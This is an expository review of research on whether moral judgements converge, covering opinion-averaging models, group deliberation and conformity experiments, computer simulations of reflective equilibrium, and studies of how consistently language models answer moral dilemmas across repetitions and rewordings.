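Most people in the surveys and repeated questionnaires answered alone. In ordinary life, people discuss moral questions with friends, relatives and colleagues, and discussion might make their judgements converge even if thinking alone doesn't.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest model of this process comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person starts with an opinion, expressed as a number, and gives a weight to every member of the group, including herself. Her weights add up to 1. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions from the round before:

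x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable it is to lie to a dying relative. Ana and Carla each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own opinion and a quarter to each of theirs.

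| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Round 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Ben's opinion in round 1, for example, is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5. The gap between Ana's and Carla's opinions halves in every round, and all three opinions approach 5.

The final value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which Ben's counts for half because both of the others listen to him. If Ben and Carla swapped roles, so that the others listened to her, the final value would be 6.5. The result therefore depends on who listens to whom, and people don't always listen most to whoever is right. Because an average can't be lower than the lowest opinion or higher than the highest, no opinion ever leaves the range in which the group began. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) states this as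 a general property of the model. If the correct rating is 1, Ana, Ben and Carla will never reach it.

Everyone ends at the same value if they all keep some weight on their own opinion and at least one person's opinion reaches everybody else, directly or through others. Two circles of friends who ignore each other can settle on different values. People who give no weight to their own opinion may never settle, as when two people each adopt the other's view completely and so swap opinions for ever.

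Other models can leave lasting disagreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people keep giving some weight to their first opinion. If Ana, Ben and Carla gave it half their weight in every round, they would end at about 2.8, 4.5 and 8.2. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people take a simple average of the opinions close enough to their own, so agreement can depend on the person in the middle. If "close enough" means within three points, Ana and Ben meet at 3 and Carla stays at 10. If it means within six points, Ben is close enough to both of the others, and all three agree on 5.1 in the second round.

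### Information, argument and conformity

These models describe how far people move, but not why. Suppose a woman objects to ending a patient's life support. She may change her mind because of new information, such as a nurse telling her that the patient can't recover. She may be persuaded by an argument, for instance if someone asks whether she would have objected to never starting the treatment. Or she may conform, changing her mind because of what the others think and not because of their reasons.

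Psychologists distinguish two forms of conformity. In informational conformity, a group member takes the others' verdicts as evidence that she is wrong. In normative conformity, she goes along with them in public but keeps her own view. Either form could produce the numbers in Ana, Ben and Carla's table.

Researchers can detect normative conformity by asking for a private rating after the discussion, because someone who only went along with the group should return to her own verdict. A private rating can't separate the other causes, since information, arguments and informational conformity can all change what people privately think. Researchers can isolate conformity by showing people others' verdicts without reasons. They can isolate the effect of information or arguments by giving people facts or arguments on paper without revealing what anyone else thinks, as in the experiments on arguments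 described earlier.

*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reviews four experiments on moral conformity. In one, from 2017, participants saw what percentage of other people favoured each side of a dilemma. They moved towards the majority when it supported the moral rule, but not when it supported breaking the rule for the greater good. Two others compared public with private answers and reached opposite results. In a 2019 study, people who conformed to a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes too, while in a 2018 study people adjusted their answers to suit an observer but kept their private views. Knowing what others think can therefore produce agreement on its own, but it is unclear how often that agreement is sincere.

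### Which groups reach consensus

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied discussion in two live audiences, with 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience judged four acts:

- a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception;
- parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers don't find the family;
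- a couple choose an abortion in the 20th week of pregnancy;
- researchers delete an apparently self-aware AI program that has asked them not to.

Each person privately rated how acceptable the act was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per case to agree on a number. The researchers told them there was no advantage in agreeing, and groups that couldn't agree wrote an X. Finally, the people in Buenos Aires rated the acts again in private.

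The questions were divisive, with 34 to 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the case. Even so, about 73% of the final private ratings came from people whose group had agreed. People may underestimate how easily groups reach agreement. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) found that pairs who discussed an issue face to face reached consensus more often than was expected by people who only imagined the conversation.

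Groups agreed less often when their members started further apart. Navajas and colleagues also wanted to know whether two people with similar views usually win over the third, or whether someone in the middle brings the extremes together. A group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more often than one that starts at 0, 5 and 10 if majorities win, and less often if the middle person mediates.

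The results favoured mediation. Evenly spaced groups agreed more often, though this effect was weak in the larger audience. Groups also agreed more often when the middle member was confident and the member with the lowest rating was not. The middle member's first rating had the most influence on the agreed number, and more than it would have had if groups had averaged their ratings. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with moderate views "confident grays". They were not rare, since 29% of those who rated an act 5 gave their confidence as 8 or more.

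Noise could explain part of this. The researchers asked 98 students to rate the same acts twice without discussing them, with a quiz about city populations in between, and then combined their answers into imaginary groups of three. Evenly spaced groups still moved together slightly more than uneven ones. But noise can't explain why so many people gave up extreme views, because only 12.8% of the students with extreme ratings changed their minds, compared with 45.5% of those who had taken part in a discussion.

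The private ratings suggest that some of the agreement was sincere. In groups that had agreed, the final rating of a person at one extreme depended about two-thirds on her own first rating and one-third on that of the person at the other extreme. In groups that had not agreed, the other person's rating had almost no influence. But people who were already willing to move were probably more likely to agree, so this doesn't prove that reaching agreement changed anyone's mind. Nobody recorded the conversations, so it's unclear whether the middle members offered good arguments or just named a number that both sides could accept.

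Agreement within groups did not bring the audience as a whole closer together. The table gives the standard deviation of the ratings at each stage:

| Case | Before discussion | Numbers agreed by groups | Private ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Baby | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Abortion | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| AI program | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

If every member of every group had privately adopted the average of the group's first ratings, the standard deviation would have fallen by about 42%. Instead it rose in three of the four cases. Some people probably moved back towards their first rating. The influence of the middle member may also have kept the audience divided, because a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 will settle near 9, while one that starts at 0, 1 and 10 will settle near 1.

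This could also help explain group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to make a group's average opinion more extreme. The first of those groups has an average of 6.3, so settling near 9 moves it further from the midpoint. In Buenos Aires, the average became more extreme in 41% of debates, became less extreme in 43% and didn't change in the rest. Counting only how many groups agreed would not reveal these shifts.

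### Whether the group's verdict lasts in private

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) found that groups made more utilitarian moral judgements than individuals did. Simply averaging the members' opinions should not produce this shift. Participants judged characters who broke a moral rule for the greater good. In one case, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, but keeps quiet so that a trade deal creating 10,000 jobs can go ahead. Keshmirian describes two experiments with such cases in her thesis.

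In the first, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five privately rated 16 such decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of the decisions, spending up to three minutes on each, and agreed on a rating for each. Everyone then rated all 16 again in private. The eight undiscussed decisions showed how much ratings would change through repetition alone.

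Groups were more willing than individuals to accept the rule-breaking. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 45% higher for group verdicts than for the first private ratings. But when people answered alone again, their ratings returned to where they had started, and didn't differ between the cases they had discussed and the others. If new information or good arguments had persuaded them, at least some of the change should have lasted. The result looks more like normative conformity, in which people go along with a verdict they don't privately agree with.

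Normative conformity explains why members went along with the group, but not why groups leaned towards the greater good. Keshmirian suggests that breaking a moral rule is stressful, but less so in a group. In the second experiment, 70 people in 15 groups discussed eight of the cases by video call and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. They were less anxious after the group discussion than after the first private ratings, as this explanation predicts. But they were least anxious after the final private ratings, when their approval had, if anything, fallen, so they may just have become less anxious as they got used to the cases.

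A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, also casts doubt on the stress explanation. If being in a group made breaking moral rules less upsetting, groups should have given the rules less weight than individuals did. The study used a statistical model to separate how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to moral rules and how reluctant they are to act at all. Groups responded more strongly to consequences than individuals did, but did not differ from them in their response to rules or their reluctance to act.

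The second experiment also makes it less certain that the shift disappears in private. The average rating was 3.87 at first, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. More than half of the increase remained, although neither the remaining increase nor the fall from the group rating was statistically significant. Participants discussed every case this time, so simply rating the cases again might have caused part of the change.

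A study that records only the group verdict can't show whether members' private opinions changed. Keshmirian mentions a 2020 study in which students also became more utilitarian in groups, but the researchers didn't ask for their private opinions afterwards. The studies that did ask waited only minutes. People who had just announced a number together might have stuck to it in private to avoid contradicting themselves, then gone back to their old view a week later.

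### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can also make a disagreement more orderly without ending it. Suppose three people are choosing between laws that would ban assisted dying, allow it for the terminally ill, or allow it for any adult.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Ban | Terminally ill | Any adult |
| Emil | Terminally ill | Any adult | Ban |
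| Farah | Any adult | Ban | Terminally ill |

Dora and Farah prefer a ban to a law for the terminally ill. Dora and Emil prefer that law to one for any adult. But Emil and Farah prefer a law for any adult to a ban. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer another option. Social scientists call this a majority cycle.

The cause is Farah's ranking. Dora and Emil both see the options as running from strict to permissive, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Farah puts the middle option, the law for the terminally ill, last, perhaps because she thinks the law should treat everyone alike. If she saw the issue as the others do, she would rank it second, and it would beat each alternative by two votes to one. The three would still have different favourites, but their preferences would be single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed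 on one line so that each person's preference declines on both sides of their favourite.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) uses data from deliberative polls to test whether discussion has this effect. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree on a verdict, and they answer the questionnaires individually, so they have less reason than Keshmirian's groups to go along with a view they don't hold.

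The researchers measured how close a group was to single-peakedness by the largest share of its members whose rankings fitted one common line. In the example, this share would rise from two of the three members to all three when Farah changed her ranking. Participants in the polls were closer to single-peakedness after deliberating than before. List and colleagues found a larger increase on less salient issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. They also found that the increase did not result merely from people coming to agree on the answer.

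This is convergence on how to see a question, and a study that compared only people's favourite options could miss it. Learning may be part of the cause, since the same researchers found in an earlier analysis that most of the movement came from participants who ended up knowing the most. But the polls combine information, argument and exposure to other people's opinions, so comparing answers before and after can't show how much each contributed. The briefing materials might also have presented the options along a single line. In that case, some participants may have adopted the organisers' view of the issue, and someone like Farah may have dropped a reasonable objection because nobody else was discussing it.

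## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

In the experiments on counterexamples and paired cases, people took only a few steps towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which their principles and their verdicts on cases fit each other. Philosophers have recently written computer programs that run the whole process thousands of times from different starting points. These simulations can test the old objection that people could follow the method perfectly and still reach different conclusions. They can't show what real people would conclude.

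### Different starting points and different routes

In a 1974 review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, Peter Singer objected that reflective equilibrium was too subjective, because people's conclusions would depend on the convictions they started with. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted by Brun and colleagues). In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that even if each starting point led to only one equilibrium, people with different starting points could still reach different ones, whereas one might expect rational people who follow a good method without mistakes to converge.

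Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that the result can also depend on the order of revisions. Thomson's changes of mind show how this could happen. Someone who notices that her principle about letting five people die conflicts with her verdict on the switch can give up the principle, as Thomson did in 1985, or reverse the verdict, as Thomson did in 2008.

Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium but declined to guess. His critics and defenders speculated about the answer, but they used descriptions of the method that were too vague to test.

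### Commitments, a theory and a score

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into exact rules in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Their model starts with a list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and a list of valid arguments that connect them. These lists stay the same throughout.

A simulated person, usually called an agent, has commitments (C) and a theory (T). Her commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can accept a sentence, its negation or neither, but not both. Her commitments may still conflict, for example if she accepts a principle and a verdict that it rules out. Her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be consistent.

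Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory on three aims. Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments:

account = 1 − (mismatch / n)²

Here n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. The mismatch rises by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the agent has no view. Because the formula squares the mismatch, the first misfit adds a small penalty and each further one adds a larger penalty.

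Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of implications)²

The implications include the principles themselves. A theory with only one principle always scores 1, however little it implies.

Faithfulness discourages the agent from abandoning the convictions she started with:

faithfulness = 1 − (initial commitments lost / n)²

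An initial commitment is lost if she drops it or reverses it. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score, Z, is a weighted average of the three, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The agent first chooses the theory that scores highest with her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that score highest with that theory, and keeps alternating until neither step changes anything. When several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses one of them at random.

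### Thomson's verdicts in the model

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the model with four sentences from Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's views. The agent starts with Thomson's three original verdicts, that diverting the trolley is allowed but pushing the man and framing an innocent person are not. The fourth sentence, the principle about letting five people die, contradicts the first verdict and implies the other two. Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

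With these weights, the formulas give the following scores:

| Theory and commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict is a principle of its own; commitments unchanged | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The principle about letting five die; commitments unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The same principle, now accepted; switch verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

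The agent begins by choosing a theory. The principle contradicts one of her commitments, which adds 1 to the mismatch, and she hasn't yet accepted the principle, which adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3 / 4)², or 0.894. Treating her three verdicts as three separate principles would fit better, but would score lower overall because it is so unsystematic, so she adopts the principle.

She then revises her commitments. If she accepted the principle but kept her verdict on the switch, the score would be 0.966. If she dropped that verdict and took no view, it would be 0.991. She gets the highest score, 0.994, by accepting that the bystander must not divert the trolley. No further change to the theory or the commitments would raise the score, so the process ends at the position Thomson took in 2008.

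This doesn't show that Thomson was right to change her verdict. The weight on faithfulness is so low that reversing one of three initial convictions lowers the agent's score by only 0.006 points, and the outcome changes if systematicity has less weight.

### Fixed points and global optima

Suppose the weights are 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Treating each verdict as a principle now scores 0.946, more than the 0.926 for the principle about letting five die. The agent therefore keeps all three verdicts. Her verdict on the switch implies that the principle about letting five die is false, so she accepts that too, and her score rises to 0.95.

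At this point she stops. If she adopted the principle without changing her commitments, her score would fall to 0.825. If she reversed her verdict on the switch without changing her theory, it would fall to 0.90. If she did both, and also accepted the principle, she would score 0.994. She has reached a fixed point, a state that the process no longer changes, but not a global optimum, a state with the highest possible score. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare this kind of search to looking for the best square on a chessboard while seeing only one row or column at a time.

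Beisbart and colleagues proved that every agent reaches a fixed point. The agent changes her theory or commitments only when this raises the score, so she can never return to a state she has left. Since there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theories, she must eventually stop. The proof assumes that the list of sentences and arguments stays the same, which it seldom does for real people.

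Stopping is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the best available view. In the first tests by Beisbart and colleagues, which used one small network of arguments and 500 random starting positions, 95% of the fixed points were global optima. Freivogel and Cacean ran a much larger test, with 200 networks, 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model. Two versions used the original scoring and two used linear scoring, which leaves out the squaring. One version of each kind let agents reconsider all their commitments or their whole theory in a single step, as in the original model. The other let them change their view of only one sentence per step. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives these results:

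| Version | Fixed points that were global optima | Global optima that agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original scoring, unlimited changes | 76% | 49% |
| Linear scoring, unlimited changes | 73% | 33% |
| Original scoring, one change at a time | 33% | 27% |
| Linear scoring, one change at a time | 45% | 14% |

Real people probably resemble the agents who change one thing at a time, since nobody can compare every possible moral theory at once. Most of these agents got stuck at a view they could have improved, and this happened more often when there were more sentences to consider. A person may likewise feel that her principles and verdicts have settled, although she would prefer a very different combination if she could see it.

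### How often agents reached the same view

Freivogel used the model to test whether agents end up agreeing. He had a computer generate 13,000 networks, each linking seven sentences and their negations through five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content. In each network, two agents started with different random commitments, which gave 26,000 starting points.

He counted only full equilibria, which are fixed points that are global optima and in which the agent accepts exactly what her theory implies. Agents reached at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of the starting points. Of these starting points, 10,440 (77%) led to only one full equilibrium.

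In the other 23%, an agent could start with the same commitments and arguments and still reach different equilibria, because she sometimes had to break a tie at random. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent accepts five verdicts, A to E. One principle implies A, B and C but rules out D. Another implies C, D and E but rules out B. The principles are equally good, so she chooses one at random. She ends up accepting B and rejecting D if she chooses the first, and the opposite if she chooses the second.

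Agreement between two agents was much less common. In 2,444 networks, each agent's starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these (27%), both agents reached the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points. But he deliberately varied how many sentences the two agents disagreed about at the start, so the 27% depends partly on how many pairs started close together.

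These results support Kelly and McGrath. People can follow the method correctly and reach different equilibria, and sometimes even one person's starting point doesn't determine where she ends up. Freivogel concludes that complete agreement is too strict a standard and that several views can be justified. He therefore also tested whether agents at least moved closer together.

### Compatibility and similarity

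Two agents' commitments are compatible if one person could hold all of them without contradiction. Similarity compares the commitments sentence by sentence. The distance between two agents rises by 2 for each sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, and by 1 for each sentence on which only one of them has a view:

similarity = 1 − distance / 2n

Measures of similarity and compatibility can give different results. Suppose one agent has a view only on the judge and another has a view only on the footbridge. With four sentences in total, their distance is 2 and their similarity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Their commitments are compatible, because someone could accept both verdicts. Now suppose two agents have views on all four sentences and disagree only about the switch. Their similarity is also 0.75, but their commitments are incompatible.

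In Freivogel's simulations, 7% of pairs of agents were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 83% stayed that way, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible. Some compatible pairs became incompatible because the only theories that could accommodate both agents' commitments were too unsystematic, so each agent chose a simpler theory that ruled out the other's.

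The agents' views probably converged less than the rise in compatible pairs from 7% to 31% suggests. A pair automatically counts as incompatible if either agent's commitments contradict each other, and Freivogel says this is why so few pairs were compatible at the start. Commitments in a full equilibrium never contradict each other, so the share of compatible pairs could rise just because each agent had removed the contradictions in her own views.

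Freivogel and Cacean's simulations allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, since about 55% of their random starting positions were consistent. If the same share were consistent here, both agents would have started out consistent in only about 30% of pairs. The 7% of pairs that were compatible would then be about 23% of the pairs that could have been compatible. There would still be an increase, from 23% to 31%, but a much smaller one.

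Similarity is better evidence of convergence because a contradiction within one agent's commitments doesn't automatically lower it. Similarity also rose, but only slightly. The increase was a little larger for pairs that started far apart, but agents who started with similar commitments still tended to end with similar ones. The method therefore reduced the effect of the agents' starting points but didn't remove it.

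Freivogel suggests that systematicity causes the convergence, because it leads agents to choose from a small number of simple theories. In further simulations, more pairs ended up compatible when systematicity had a high weight than when it had a low one. If Freivogel is right, agents converge partly because they all prefer simple theories, and real people may not. Someone who thinks morality is a collection of separate duties has no reason to give up a firm verdict for a simpler theory.

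### Many starting positions and few end positions

The most extreme version of the objection is that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 networks and had agents start from every possible set of commitments. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, so there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 such sets, excluding the empty one. In a typical network, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different end positions.

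The small number of end positions answers the worry that there could be as many equilibria as starting points, but it comes largely from the scoring. A theory with one principle gets the highest possible score for systematicity. Seven sentences and their negations can supply only 14 such principles, so agents who prefer these theories can't end up in hundreds of different positions.

Although there were few end positions, every sentence in all 30 networks was part of at least one of them, and so was its negation. This too follows almost directly from the scoring. An agent who starts with a single principle and accepts exactly what it implies already scores 1 on every aim, so she has nothing to revise. Nearly any sentence can serve as such a principle, including the negation of another agent's principle.

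The possible end positions from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. The method therefore limits what a particular person can conclude from her own convictions, but there is no verdict that it rules out for everyone. Freivogel replies that people who reach drastically different conclusions should doubt whether they are in equilibrium and start revising again. His agents couldn't do this because they knew nothing about each other.

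### How far the results carry over

Freivogel counted only full equilibria, which excluded nearly half of his starting points. He argues that it is unfair to blame the method for views that fall short of its standard. This is reasonable for deciding whether people can justifiably disagree, but the excluded cases matter for whether people who use the method will come to agree, because real people can't check whether they have found a global optimum. Only 5% of all 13,000 pairs had exactly one full equilibrium each and reached the same one. Freivogel also chose his weights because they made full equilibria common, although he reports that his main findings held when he varied them.

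Seven sentences are very few for a moral theory. Rechnitzer's full reconstruction of Thomson's views has 25, which gives about 850 billion possible sets of commitments. A larger topic probably leaves more room for ties, so Freivogel expects people outside the model to reach a unique equilibrium less often. Random arguments may also differ from the arguments in real ethics, where a few principles might imply many verdicts. If so, real moral views might be easier to systematise than random ones, and people might agree more than the simulated agents did.

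The weights matter most in the versions with linear scoring. Freivogel and Cacean proved that when account has more weight than faithfulness, the commitments in a global optimum are always exactly what the theory implies. When faithfulness has more weight, an agent in a global optimum never gives up any initial commitment, so two agents who contradicted each other at the start would still do so at the end. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether lasting disagreement is merely possible or certain. The behaviour of all four versions depends so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the model performs.

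### Judging one case at a time

In Freivogel's model, the route can affect the result only through random choices between tied options, so he didn't directly test Bonevac's worry about the order of revisions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which agents meet cases one after another, as philosophers do when someone invents a new trolley problem.

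Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features in which other cases may differ from the central case. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the tolerance or choose a new central case.

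Suppose an agent's rule is to accept any case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two features but seems acceptable to her. She can cover it by moving the centre of her rule to either NYYN or YYYY, which are equally small changes. She will later accept NNYN if she chose NYYN, but reject it if she chose YYYY. Two people could therefore agree about every case so far and still judge the next one differently.

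Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents, designing the simulation so that every agent would reach an equilibrium. When the agents started with different rules, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents that started with the same rule diverged less, but they still tended to diverge, especially when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each intuition could create a conflict that agents could resolve in different ways. Groups came close to full agreement only when the agents also saw the cases in the same order, had intuitions about the same share of them, ranked the features in the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts.

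This model makes agreement harder than it might be for real people in two ways. First, agents could never revise a verdict, so early verdicts constrained all later ones, whereas a person who notices that her first verdict has led her to an odd rule can change it. Second, Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted how many different equilibria a group reached, so two rules that differed on only a few cases counted as a failure to agree. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding the trivial ones that accept or reject everything, so two agents would rarely share one by luck. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the route to an equilibrium can matter than of how far apart people would end up.

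### Agents who communicate, and agreement on justice alone

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that real people reach agreement by talking to each other, and later tested this in a model where agents announce their verdicts. According to Brun and colleagues, an agent in this model treats others' verdicts as precedents, especially when her rule and her intuition conflict. Agents were more likely to settle on the same rule when more of them communicated with each other. But they shared verdicts and not arguments, so the result is closer to informational conformity than to persuasion. They might have agreed just as readily on a different rule if different agents had judged first.

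Folke Tersman has proposed another way for people to take account of each other. He argues that if someone as competent as you disagrees with one of your moral judgements, you shouldn't treat it as a considered judgement, and so shouldn't use it as a starting point. People would then start with fewer conflicting convictions and be less likely to reach radically different equilibria. But Tersman accepts that the fewer judgements people start with, the more theories will fit those judgements equally well, so even one person is less likely to reach a unique equilibrium.

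People may not need to agree on a whole moral theory to live together. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls asked whether citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. Ideally, each citizen would also reach those principles through reflective equilibrium. The society would then be in equilibrium even though its members still disagreed about religion and much of ethics.

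Lohse (2024) simulated such a society with a version of the Beisbart model in which agents revise their views piece by piece. The agents start with different commitments and don't influence one another, but they share a network of arguments that connects several moral doctrines to one conception of justice. Lohse varied these connections and recorded whether the agents' final views included the conception. Consensus was more likely when more of the doctrines implied the conception. This fits Rawls's assumption that most of the doctrines in a society would have to support its principles of justice. However, Lohse also found signs that consensus could arise in another way.

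It isn't surprising that agents agree on a conclusion when most of their doctrines imply it. Lohse regards the results as a benchmark for more realistic simulations. The simulation takes as given what each doctrine implies about justice, but whether a real society could reach such a consensus depends on what its religions and moral outlooks actually imply.

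## Language models asked the same moral question repeatedly

The agents in those simulations followed rules for revising their views. A language model has no such process, because its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer) stay fixed after training.

Researchers can ask a model the same moral question over time in several ways. They can send the same prompt in a new conversation each time. They can ask again within one conversation, perhaps after disputing the first answer. Or they can put the question to successive versions of the model.

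Repeating a prompt in separate conversations measures only random variation in the model's answers, and earlier answers can't affect later ones as they can when a person is asked again. Within a single conversation, the input includes the earlier messages, so the first answer can influence the second. A new version of the model has different parameters, so a different verdict from it is the closest equivalent to a person's lasting change of mind.

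### Random sampling and wording

A model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If someone repeatedly asks whether the bystander may divert the trolley, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, about one answer in ten will be "no".

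A setting called temperature (T) controls how much randomness there is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

probability of "yes" = 0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises that probability to 0.996, and close to 0 the model practically always says "yes". An operator can therefore make a model's answers more repeatable without changing how strongly its parameters favour one verdict. Repeatability figures from studies that used different temperatures are not comparable.

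Rewording a question changes the input, so it can change the probabilities of the model's answers even if the meaning stays the same. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this effect.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured both sources of variation with 1.35 million answers from ten models, collected between June and August 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna; and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each of the 20 dilemmas offered a choice between an act that breaks a moral rule for the greater good and one that keeps the rule.

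In one part of the study, the models rated how acceptable, right or advisable each course of action was. Each dilemma had 24 rating questions with different scales and wordings, but a model's answers should all have implied the same view. They mostly did, with a typical spread of 0.14 on a scale from −1 (for the rule) to 1 (for the greater good). In the median case, wording accounted for 90% of the remaining variation and random sampling for 10%.

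### The same prompt again

Huang also sent the same 920 prompts to three models a second time, with their reasoning modes off and the temperature at 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna matched its earlier answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days.

Luna's answers thus changed about as often as people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. People reversed 14% of those verdicts within a week or so. But Luna's average position shifted by only 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1 because the changes cancelled out, as expected if a model with fixed parameters answers partly at random.

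Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested older models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody was at fault, or say that they needed more information. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%.

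The models were least stable on cases that seem open to several verdicts, as people were with evenly matched kidney patients. The more a model's answers to the original post varied, as measured by entropy, the more likely its verdict was to change when the researchers rewrote the post. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

### The same conflict told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each post in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Changes of perspective retold the conflict either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's usual language. The remaining edits added a short remark that might sway the reader. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

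The four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on these posts. The researchers compared each verdict with the model's usual verdict on the original:

| Model | Verdict varied over three identical runs | Verdict changed after a surface edit | Verdict changed after a change of perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
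| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits caused no more change than repetition did. This comparison understates the effect of the edits, because three runs give a model more chances to vary than a single new answer does. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, an 8.3% rate of disagreement over three runs means about 3 to 5.5% of single answers differ from its usual one. Irrelevant details therefore probably changed some verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

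Changes of perspective had a much larger effect. The researchers report that 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts under surface edits but not under a change of perspective. This is higher than the 24.3% in the table, presumably because four models judged two such rewrites of each dilemma.

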